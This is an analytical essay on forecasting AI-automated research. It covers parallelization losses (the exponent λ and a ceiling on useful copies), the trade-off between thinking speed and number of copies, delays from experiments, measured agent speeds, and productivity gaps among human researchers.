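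Even an agent that is always busy may not replace a researcher. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, meaning Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a later review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not rule out a very large increase in labor, since labor can grow much faster than progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which is more direct evidence against counting agents as researchers.

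## Why doubling the copies does not double the work

The company in Greenblatt and Lifland's example runs the equivalent of 10 million researchers on eight-hour days, but together they would not do 10 million times the research of one, even if each were as good as the best human. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why by comparing research with manufacturing. A second identical factory can double a company's output, but a second research team that does the same work as the first produces the same design again, which is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up research only if the company can divide the work into different useful tasks, have researchers do them at the same time, and combine the results.

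### Where the extra work goes

Extra copies duplicate some of the work that others are doing. Suppose a laboratory has 100 promising ideas for improving training, and each researcher picks one at random without telling the others. A hundred researchers will try about 63 different ideas on average, and 200 will try about 87, so doubling the staff increases the number of ideas tested by about 37 percent. With a shared list of who is doing what, 100 researchers could test all 100 ideas, but a second hundred would then have nothing new to test until someone thought of more. Repeating an experiment still has some value, because it can catch a mistake.

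Other work has to happen in order. A researcher tuning a new training method may need the result of one run before choosing the settings for the next. If that takes five runs of a week each, it takes five weeks however many researchers there are. A laboratory with plenty of compute could try many settings at once, but most of those runs would be wasted. Trammell adds that many computations within a single run must also wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but finishing a single run sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

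Communication takes time too. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this argument about software teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If each person spends 1 percent of the working day communicating with each colleague, a team of 50 does as much as about 25 people who never have to communicate, and a team of 100 does as much as one. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Companies reduce this overhead by splitting staff into groups, but people then know less about other groups' work and are more likely to duplicate it.

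Finally, someone has to merge the results. Two changes to a training program may each work alone but fail together, so a laboratory can't test each change separately and add them all. With 100 changes, there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict. If people have to approve each change, their reading time also limits how fast changes can be merged.

### The exponent λ

Most forecasters represent all of these losses with one exponent. It comes from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues write as

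rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and a higher β means that finding improvements gets harder more quickly. λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Forethought illustrates λ by saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month, a version of an example from Brooks. That example is about waiting rather than duplication, but in practice λ has come to cover every loss from working in parallel.

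The table shows the gain from 30 copies at several values of λ, before the labor exponent α reduces it further. The third column also includes the 30-fold thinking speed of the full automation benchmark.

| λ | Work of 30 copies, relative to one | Serial labor if each copy also thinks 30 times faster | Copies needed to do twice the work of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 83 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 164 | 4 |
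| 0.6 | 7.7 | 231 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 324 | 2.7 |

Forethought's 0.6 for λ is a median assumption. Its main simulation samples the product of λ and α, rather than λ alone, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6 with a median of 0.3. If α is 0.5, λ would have to be 1.2 to reach the top of that range, which means doubling the researchers would more than double their work. The highest values therefore make sense only if α is above 0.5, so that labor accounts for more than half of software progress.

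The AI Futures Model uses an exponent of 0.5 by default, and only for coding. It adds up human and AI coding labor before applying the exponent, so in the model AI copies lose as much from working in parallel as people do. The model handles research taste separately, so the 0.5 doesn't describe researchers who also decide what to study. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 for technology in general, which means 30 researchers would do almost 13 times the work of one.

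METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a single exponent for labor to cover both the losses from parallel work and labor's share in research. Its assumptions put this exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35. Thirty times as much parallel labor would then raise research output by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3, compared with 2.8 at Forethought's median. METR calls its inputs "basically educated guesses". In its simulations, compute growth contributes more to research than labor growth does, because compute grows so fast and extra parallel labor translates poorly into serial labor.

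Greenblatt and Lifland use two values of the exponent λ. They compare an AI company of 4,000 people with a much slower one of 800 and an automated one with 200,000 AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that readers who expect the slow company to do far worse than the ordinary one should also expect the automated company to do far better. This argument works only if the two steps are about equally large. Because he expected the losses from parallel work to grow with the number of researchers, he made the step up in numbers 50-fold and the step down only fivefold. Each step then changes parallel labor by a factor of about 3 if λ is 0.7 below 4,000 researchers and 0.3 above. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 would balance the steps equally well. The exponents therefore reflect how much extra loss the comparison allows for, an amount Greenblatt considers generous.

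If λ falls as the number of researchers grows, the gain from multiplying researchers depends on how many the laboratory started with, which it doesn't when λ is constant. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 30-fold increase in researchers multiplies parallel labor by 5.3 at a laboratory that grows from 800 to 24,000, but by only 2.8 at one that grows from 4,000 to 120,000.

Past growth can't settle the value of λ because it mainly shows the ratio of λ to β. In Jones's formula, when growth is steady, technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research and estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio of 1.2 fits both a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises 30-fold, the rate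 of progress rises 7.7-fold with the higher λ and 2.8-fold with the lower one. Past research workforces grew gradually while ideas were getting harder to find, so the data don't separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Even at 0.3, ten billion copies would do a thousand times the work of one. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, since the engineers could then test many changes at once.

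Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean any way of dividing research, carrying out the parts, coordinating them and combining the results, including the teams of AI agents that Anthropic has developed. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that current parallelization technology can use. If a laboratory can use 20,000 researchers, going from 4,000 to 20,000 gives it five times the effective input, and the next 100,000 researchers add nothing.

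Data from small teams could easily fail to show a ceiling on the gain from adding copies. Suppose copies can split 90 percent of a project evenly, but the other 10 percent has to be done in sequence. By Amdahl's law, 30 copies finish the project 7.7 times faster than one, the same gain as a constant λ of 0.6 gives. With 900 copies, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 9.9, while a constant λ of 0.6 gives 59. A forecaster who had measured λ correctly at 30 copies would therefore overestimate the gain from 900 by a factor of six.

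The ceiling matters most for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips and those researchers find still better algorithms. Forethought cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) might allow 1,000 times as many copies, which would turn 30,000 AI researchers into 30 million. At a constant λ of 0.6, they would do 63 times as much work with no change in speed or quality. If the company could use only 100,000 researchers, most of that gain would disappear.

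The ceiling can rise, however, and Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how fast it does:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling never gets in the way and the usual forecasts hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
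- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress won't keep accelerating indefinitely.

Forecasters often argue that an explosion is likely because AI algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them. In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires this, but it is no longer enough, because the outcome also depends on how quickly research can raise the ceiling. AI researchers could also work on raising it, though they would face the same limits on working in parallel.

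Trammell's argument that some ceiling exists is convincing, since the ten-minute example is a counterexample to any constant exponent, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up, so that a shortage of researchers has held back progress more than an inability to use them. A 30-fold increase might therefore still be below the ceiling at an AI laboratory, while a further 1,000-fold increase seems much less likely to stay below it. The ceiling applies only to the number of copies, so better research taste would raise output even if more copies did not.

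Trammell writes that earlier models leave out parallelization technology entirely. Some forecasters had still allowed for returns that fall as numbers grow, as Greenblatt does with his two exponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI population might take on the most divisible tasks first, so each later group of researchers would find the remaining work harder to share. Cunningham and colleagues also don't assume that λ is constant. But Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, keeps λ constant for automated researchers. In that model, a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth, but efficiency gains act like population growth because they let a company run more researchers. If there were a ceiling on how many researchers a laboratory could use, efficiency gains would sustain growth only until the laboratory reached it.

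### AI copies and human teams

Estimates of λ from human research may not apply to AI copies, which differ from human colleagues in ways that could raise or lower λ. Copies should be easier to coordinate. A new employee needs months to learn how a laboratory works, but a new instance can start with the same weights and context as the instances already running. Instances can also share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this when AI systems take over research from people. He adds that AI copies, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave to start a competing company.

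Forethought suggests that future copies could communicate by exchanging activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, instead of words. It guesses that better coordination might eventually improve learning efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10, but this guess is part of an estimate of how far AI could improve in the long run and does not describe the first automated researchers.

Copies of one model tend to think alike, while human researchers often disagree about what to try because their training and experience differ. A hundred copies may all prefer the same 20 of a laboratory's 100 ideas. If each copy picks one of those 20 at random, together they will test about 20 ideas. A hundred researchers with no shared preferences, each picking at random from all 100, would test about 63. Trammell considers the current lack of diversity a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred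 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

Shared errors have a similar effect on judgment. Suppose a laboratory asks n copies how promising an experiment is and averages their answers. If every copy's error is typically the same size and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, 30 copies are worth 4.4 independent judges and 900 copies are worth 5.0. However many copies it asks, the laboratory can never get beyond 5. Any correlation above zero creates a limit of this kind, so for this particular task a constant λ would be wrong even if communication were free.

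Companies could make copies more diverse by giving them different instructions or training them differently. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AI companies have solved the problem. They note that otherwise a group of AI researchers could do worse than a group of people, even if each AI matched or beat any individual person.

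Making copies easier to coordinate may also make them less diverse. If all copies read the same logs and start from the same context, they need to explain less to each other, but they are more likely to reach the same conclusions. A sensible laboratory might give copies a common context for engineering work, where it can list separate tasks, and different contexts when it wants new ideas. That would suggest a higher λ for AI systems in engineering than in open-ended research, though forecasters have little data to check this.

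### Experiments with teams of agents

An Anthropic experiment in which a team of agents wrote a C compiler shows how engineers can reduce some of these losses. Course slides from UT Austin describe a simplified version of the design, in which each agent worked in its own container, an isolated computing environment, on a copy of a shared code repository. To claim a task, an agent added a file to the repository, named after the task and containing the agent's name, so that other agents could see the task was taken.

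This prevents agents from knowingly duplicating a task, but merging their work is harder. The slides describe using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference for locating faults. Engineers can find an ordinary fault by testing smaller and smaller groups of files until one file is left. But sometimes two files work separately and fail together, so engineers have to test files in pairs. Dividing the work does not by itself make it independent, even on a project with an unusually clear standard of success.

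The compiler experiment demonstrates a way to coordinate, but estimating λ would require comparing teams of different sizes. Anthropic's comparison of nine Claude agents with two human researchers has the same drawback, because it doesn't show what three or thirty agents would have done. As of July 2026, Trammell considered the whole question barely studied.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. If 100 agents made 3.2 times as much progress as 10, λ would be about 0.5 over that range. If 1,000 agents then made only 1.5 times as much progress as 100, λ would have fallen below 0.2, suggesting that the group was approaching a ceiling. Researchers could repeat the test with better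 coordination tools to see whether the ceiling moved.

The fixed period is meant to separate the losses caused by parallel work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. It would only partly do this, because a large group may use up the easy improvements on the first day and spend the rest of the period on hard ones. A shorter period would reduce this problem but give the agents less time to learn from each other's results.

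The result would also depend on how much compute each group had. If every group had the same total compute for experiments, each agent in a larger group would have less, and the result would reflect that shortage as well as the losses from parallel work. If compute grew with the group, the extra experiments would account for some of the progress. Researchers would have to vary the number of agents and the amount of compute separately to distinguish these effects. A small model also trains quickly, so the agents would spend little time waiting for runs, and the measured λ might be too high for research on the largest models.

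Researchers could run a test that needs fewer resources by taking the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT's training and trying them in different orders and combinations. If most of the improvements work independently, a large enough team could have found them all at the same time. If many of them help only after an earlier change is in place, people probably had to find them in sequence, no matter how many people were looking.

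## What faster thinking adds and where experiments limit it

When each improvement depends on the one before, a laboratory can speed up by having its researchers think faster, but not by adding more of them. If a proof takes ten steps of a day each, and every step uses the result of the last, one researcher working at double speed finishes in five days, while two at normal speed still need ten. The fast researcher can also do anything the pair could, for example by working on one project in the morning and another in the afternoon, and has nobody to brief and no colleague's changes to merge.

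Two people have one advantage over a single faster person, because they try different ideas. Copies of one model mostly lack this advantage, so the case for speed over numbers is stronger for AI systems than for people.

Yudkowsky (2013) made an early version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He defines time, in its role as an economic resource, as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggests calling it "serial causal depth". Engineers could not have invented jet planes at the same time as internal combustion engines. Intel could have doubled its research staff to try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, but had not. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries from other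 organizations.

Yudkowsky also thought that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, but he judged that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admitted that this was an impression from a distance, and he mostly blamed human institutions. AI copies might not share those institutions' faults, so his evidence about adding scientists may not apply to them, but the argument about dependent steps applies to any researcher.

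### Speed and copies in the formula

In the simple production function, with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, multiplying the number of copies by n multiplies the rate of software progress by n^0.3, while multiplying the speed by n multiplies it by n^0.5. The table shows five ways to split the same 900-fold increase in thinking between copies and speed.

| Copies | Speed | Gain from copies | Gain from speed | Software progress, relative to before |
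|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 9 | 100 | 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 900 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The middle row is the full automation benchmark. Forethought prints the exponent on copies as α to the power λ, but the result of 2.8 comes from α times λ. A forecaster who knows only that research labor has risen 900-fold can't tell whether progress will be 8 or 30 times faster. Each time the laboratory halves its copies and doubles their speed, the rate of progress rises by 15 percent. However, a company that runs its models faster usually gets fewer tokens in total, so the five rows would not cost the same.

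The advantage of speed over copies depends on how much efficiency researchers lose by working in parallel. If λ were 1, all five rows would give 30. If it were 0.3, copies alone would make progress only 2.8 times faster, while speed alone would still make it 30 times faster.

The growth equation in Forethought's simulation applies λ to speed as well as copies, whereas this estimate applies it only to copies. Entering the benchmark's 900-fold increase in hours of thinking into that equation would give 7.7, whatever the mix of copies and speed, which is about half the benchmark's speedup of 15. To get 15 from it, a forecaster first has to convert speed into an equally useful number of copies. At a λ of 0.6, 290 copies do 30 times the work of one, so a 30-fold speedup is worth 290 copies. The benchmark then counts as 30 × 290 = 8,700 copies, and 8,700^0.3 is about 15. Forethought's definition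 of software allows this conversion because it measures every gain in copies.

### Waiting for experiments

A fast researcher still has to wait for machines. At 30 times human speed, a two-day training run is like a two-month wait for a person. Yudkowsky notes that particle physicists similarly depend on accelerators that take years to build, and that astronomers might gain little from thinking twice as fast because they would still have to wait for telescope time. The pace of theoretical mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on human thought.

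Yudkowsky proposes checking whether a field's equipment sits idle while its researchers sleep. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that thinking limits them more than equipment does, whereas observatories schedule every minute of telescope time. By this test, AI research looks more like astronomy, since training runs continue overnight and idle chips waste money. But a full schedule shows only that machine time is scarce, and researchers with more time to think could still choose better runs or learn more from old ones.

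Companies can also spend more on whatever is slowing them down. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could buy faster brains for researchers, so people had less reason to build faster instruments. If faster thinking became cheap to buy, companies would spend more on instruments. But building instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so equipment could still limit a rapid acceleration.

A hypothetical project with ten rounds shows how much waiting matters. In each round, a human researcher thinks and codes for three days, then waits two days for a run that uses the laboratory's whole cluster of chips. The project takes 50 days, 40 percent of them spent waiting. The table shows what happens when an AI that thinks 30 times faster takes over.

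| Way of working | Days of thinking | Days of waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1 |
| AI, same experiments | 1 | 20 | 21 | 2.4 |
| AI, eight of the ten runs cut to half a day | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| AI, also stops one full run after half a day | 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

With the same experiments, the AI spends 95 percent of its time waiting. In the third row it replaces most of the runs with smaller ones and puts twice as much thought into designing and interpreting them, which more than doubles the speedup. In the last row it also watches the two remaining full runs and stops one that is going badly.

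The speedup in the last row is close to the 5.5 that the production function gives for the same thinking speed, but the two estimates diverge at higher speeds. An AI that thinks 900 times faster than a person would still need 6.6 days for the project, a speedup of 7.6, while the production function gives 30. To get near 30, researchers would have to keep finding smaller or more informative experiments as their thinking got faster.

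How far a laboratory could shrink its experiments is uncertain. Forethought reports that the AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers how they would fare with a tenth of their compute, and the researchers expected progress to be 40 percent slower. With α at 0.5, the production function gives a slowdown of 68 percent, so the researchers seem to think they could manage with smaller experiments better than the formula implies. But their answers were guesses that assumed today's balance of people and chips. A laboratory with 900 times the labor would probably have shrunk its experiments already. Forethought also writes that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Small runs can't replace those if a method behaves differently at full size.

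The AI can also use its idle time by working on several projects at once. In the last row of the table, it thinks for only 2 days out of 8.5, so it could handle four such projects. None of them would finish sooner, and the AI would in effect be four researchers working in parallel, with the usual losses from parallel work. At a λ of 0.6, four simultaneous projects yield about 2.3 times as much as one, so a fast AI that fills all its waiting time this way gives up part of its advantage over slower copies. The four projects also need 26 days of cluster time within 8.5 days, so the laboratory would need three more clusters or even smaller runs.

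METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once. Because these tasks overlap, it is harder to measure the benefit of the agents by timing each task.

Retraining also slows the acceleration, because an improvement to training doesn't make the AI researchers better until the company has trained a new model. In a variant of its simulation, Forethought assumes that training must take half as long each time software progress becomes twice as fast, and that the company uses part of its software gains to shorten the training. In a typical accelerating run without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, so the pace doubles after about six.

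Including retraining hardly changes the results. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one is 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. This is weaker evidence than it seems that retraining wouldn't slow progress, because the variant lets training become as short as the pace of progress requires. If some stage of training had a minimum length, however efficient the software, it would limit very rapid progress.

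### How fast AI agents are now

If people think at about 11 tokens a second, as Dean estimates, an AI would have to produce about 340 tokens a second to think 30 times faster. Leading models are much slower. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both at their highest reasoning settings. OpenAI's less capable GPT-5.6 Terra reaches 104 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measured about 80 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These speeds are 5 to 9 times Dean's estimate for people, without adjusting for AIs that reason at greater length than people do.

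An agent also loses time before it starts writing, while the model reads the context. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* compares this delay in four models with reasoning turned off. In the two GPT-5.6 models, each additional stretch of text adds more delay than the last, while in the two Claude models each stretch adds roughly the same delay. In both cases, an agent can take longer over each step late in a long research session than it did at the start.

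Agents are slow when they have to act one small step at a time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests agents on problems that change while they work. In its games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72 percent of the games and the best agent in 32 percent. On web tasks, where understanding detailed instructions matters more, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for people.

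On longer work, agents save time mainly by taking fewer steps. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares people and agents on the same computer-based tasks from several occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times faster. But they took 96.4 percent fewer actions, about one for every 28 human actions, so each action lasted about three times as long as a person's. These 2025 agents failed much more often than the people did, and the tasks they completed were probably the ones that suited them best.

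METR's experience with software tasks is similar. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically "several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete. METR attributes this partly to faster coding, but largely to agents looking up fewer things and often writing code in one go. It doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. METR's better-known "time horizon" measures how long human experts take on tasks that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing, not how fast the agent works.

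This makes it risky to apply a speed ratio from short tasks to research. An agent that writes a program in one go skips the human cycle of writing and testing, but it still has to run any experiment whose result it can't predict. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR found that agents often solve simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder.

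The largest recent set of agent running times includes no human times for comparison. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran agents on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research, and let each agent stop on its own. The median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a preliminary study, they asked two models to estimate how long they would need and how long a skilled professional would need. The estimates for a professional were about four times as long as the model's own for an earlier Fable model, and about three times as long for Sol. These estimates are weak evidence, because Sol typically overestimated its own running time by a factor of three in the main study.

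Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work, which gives a rough test of what faster thinking is worth. If tools take no time, an agent can do as much thinking by working 12 times longer as by thinking 12 times faster for the original time. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer at the longest request than at the shortest, but scored higher on only 23 percent of tasks and the same on 64 percent. It did not always use the extra time well. Of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it went to sleep after apparently finishing in 14 and was rechecking earlier work near the end in 74.

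Many of the tasks also leave little to do once the agent has an answer. More time can help on harder ones. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 36 percent on a computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour. Research is closer to the open-ended tasks, such as rebuilding a program or improving a model's training, where an agent can almost always find something else to improve. Only 31 of the 222 tasks are open-ended, so the overall results probably understate what faster thinking would add to research.

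## How much more productive the best human researchers are

Running more copies of an AI researcher, or making each copy think faster, gives a laboratory more hours of research but doesn't make each hour better. Forecasters mostly describe the quality of AI researchers by comparing them with people. The AI Futures Project, for instance, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as one whose research taste matches the top human researcher's. Its next milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", exceeds the top human researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. Converting either definition into an amount of research requires an estimate of the gap between the best and median human researchers.

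*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, measures the gap between the best and median researchers as a ratio, so doubling the gap means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is twice as good as the median, the superintelligent AI is 4 times as good as the best. At a ratio of 3.25 it is about 10 times as good, and at 6.25 it is 39 times as good. The forecast uses 3.25, so its estimate of software progress rises tenfold between the two milestones, from 25 to 250 times the rate without AI.

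In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the ratio is also one of three numbers that determine whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. The other two are how fast AI taste improves with effective compute and how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Papers and patents

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Lotka (1926) counted the papers listed for 6,891 chemists in ten years of *Chemical Abstracts* and the contributions listed for 1,325 physicists in a history of physics. The number of authors with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. Under this rule, 61 percent of authors have one paper, so the median is one, and 6 percent have ten or more.

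Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, studied papers and patents by the staff of large laboratories, whose jobs are more alike than those of chemists in general. His *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) reports that some people published at least 50 times as fast as others. The logarithm of their output roughly followed a bell curve, a pattern called a lognormal distribution. In this distribution, equal steps along the bell curve multiply output by the same ratio rather than adding a fixed number of papers.

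Shockley thought that output varies so much because research needs several abilities at once. To publish a paper, a scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write well enough, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). Someone who is 20 percent better at each would publish 4.3 times as much.

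The multiplication works only if each ability is necessary and the same person is ahead in every one. If the eight abilities were unrelated, hardly anyone would be far ahead in all of them. By the same multiplication, an AI that matches the best researcher at seven steps but is a tenth as good at the eighth would produce a tenth as much.

### Programmers and other workers

The claim that some programmers are ten times as productive as others goes back to *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers work faster at a terminal than when they hand in jobs for a computer to run later. Of the 12 experienced programmers in the study, the slowest took 170 hours to debug one program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28.

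Some of that ratio came from working conditions, since the comparison mixed people who had terminals with people who didn't, and they did not all use the same programming language. Prechelt (1999) added in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading* that a ratio between two extremes can depend on one unusually slow person. He compared slower and faster groups across many experiments and found much smaller differences. Steve McConnell, who writes about software engineering, has replied that the 1968 data still show more than a tenfold difference between best and worst after corrections.

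A forecaster needs to compare the best with the median, so even a correct ratio of best to worst is too large. If the best programmer outperforms the median by the same ratio as the median outperforms the worst, a best-to-worst ratio of 28 implies a best-to-median ratio of √28, or about 5.3, and a ratio of 10 implies about 3.2. In *Peopleware* (1987), DeMarco and Lister suggest as rules of thumb that the best programmers outperform the worst by 10 to 1 and the median by 2.5 to 1. They drew partly on contests in which pairs of coworkers from many companies did the same task separately at their own workplaces. The two coworkers in a pair differed by only about 21 percent on average, so much of the spread came either from differences between workplaces or from companies hiring people of similar ability.

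O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, claimed that large gaps in performance are normal in most kinds of work. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, the kind of distribution Lotka had described, fitted 94 percent of the samples better than a bell curve did. The researchers had published in leading journals in 54 fields.

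Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, objected that these results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Award nominations and papers in top journals are rare, so most people have none or one and a few have several. Many of the samples also leave out everyone who never succeeded. A researcher who spends years making other people's experiments work may not appear in the data. Aguinis later reanalyzed similar data with Joo and Bradley and concluded that most of the distributions have thinner tails than a pure power law, which means fewer extreme stars.

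The shape of the distribution matters because "the best human" could mean the best of a hundred people or of a million. Under Lotka's rule, the most productive of 10,000 people would produce about ten times as much as the most productive of 1,000. Under a lognormal distribution where the best of 1,000 produces 5 times the median, the best of 10,000 would produce only about 7 times the median. The lognormal seems the safer assumption for research staff, because the top researcher doesn't have enough working hours to write ten times as many papers each time the profession grows tenfold.

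### Skill, luck and resources

Luck alone can make equally able researchers look very different in productivity. Suppose 1,000 such researchers each average two discoveries a year, at random times. In a typical year, the luckiest will make about 8, four times the median. Over ten years, the luckiest will make about 35 and the median researcher 20, so the ratio falls to 1.75. Short records therefore overstate differences in skill more than long ones do.

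Skill still matters over a career. Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, as it would be if success were random. But some scientists' papers are consistently cited more than others', and the best-fitting model multiplied luck by a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career.

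Seniority also inflates the gap when researchers count papers over whole careers. Someone with 30 years' experience will have ten times as many papers as an equally productive colleague with three. Senior people may also put their names on their students' papers. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, argued that scientists give famous colleagues too much of the credit for joint work.

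Successful researchers also get more assistants and equipment, which would raise anyone's output. In an informal poll cited by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the median respondent of 185 thought that ten times as much compute would make their research 1.2 to 2 times faster. If a top researcher at an AI company produces six times as much as a colleague but has ten times the compute, the extra compute could account for a factor of 2, leaving a threefold difference in skill.

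Other errors make the gap look too small. Paper counts weight minor results and breakthroughs equally, although the best researchers probably produce more breakthroughs, and they omit the help the best researchers give colleagues. Companies also hire selectively, so their median researcher is unusually good. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. A best-to-median ratio of 3.25 within the company would then correspond to a ratio of about 10 to 33 across the whole field.

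### From one star to a whole staff

A company would not necessarily work six times faster if it replaced everyone with researchers who each produce six times as much as the median. The best researchers and their colleagues depend on each other for part of their output.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured how much colleagues depend on stars by studying the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Coauthors of stars may be productive because stars choose good coauthors, but an unexpected death removes the star for reasons unrelated to the coauthors' work, so it helps isolate the star's effect on them. The coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The decline followed shared research topics more closely than shared workplaces, so the coauthors had probably lost a source of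 ideas.

If a star had 50 collaborators and each lost 6 percent of their output, the total loss would equal the output of three of them. A count of the star's own papers would not include this loss. The study does not measure the stars' own productivity, and life scientists may depend on each other differently from researchers at an AI company.

Stars can also hold back other researchers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists and found that outsiders published more in a star's field afterwards, while the star's collaborators published less. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. So some of what a star contributes may replace work that others would have done.

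Competition for the same discoveries more directly limits the gain from adding stars. Suppose 100 researchers work in a field where 50 discoveries are within reach this year. One star makes 5 of them, and the other 99 researchers make 30. If all 100 were as good as the star, they would be able to make 500 discoveries, but only 50 are within reach until those lead to more. Output would rise from 35 to 50, a gain of 43 percent.

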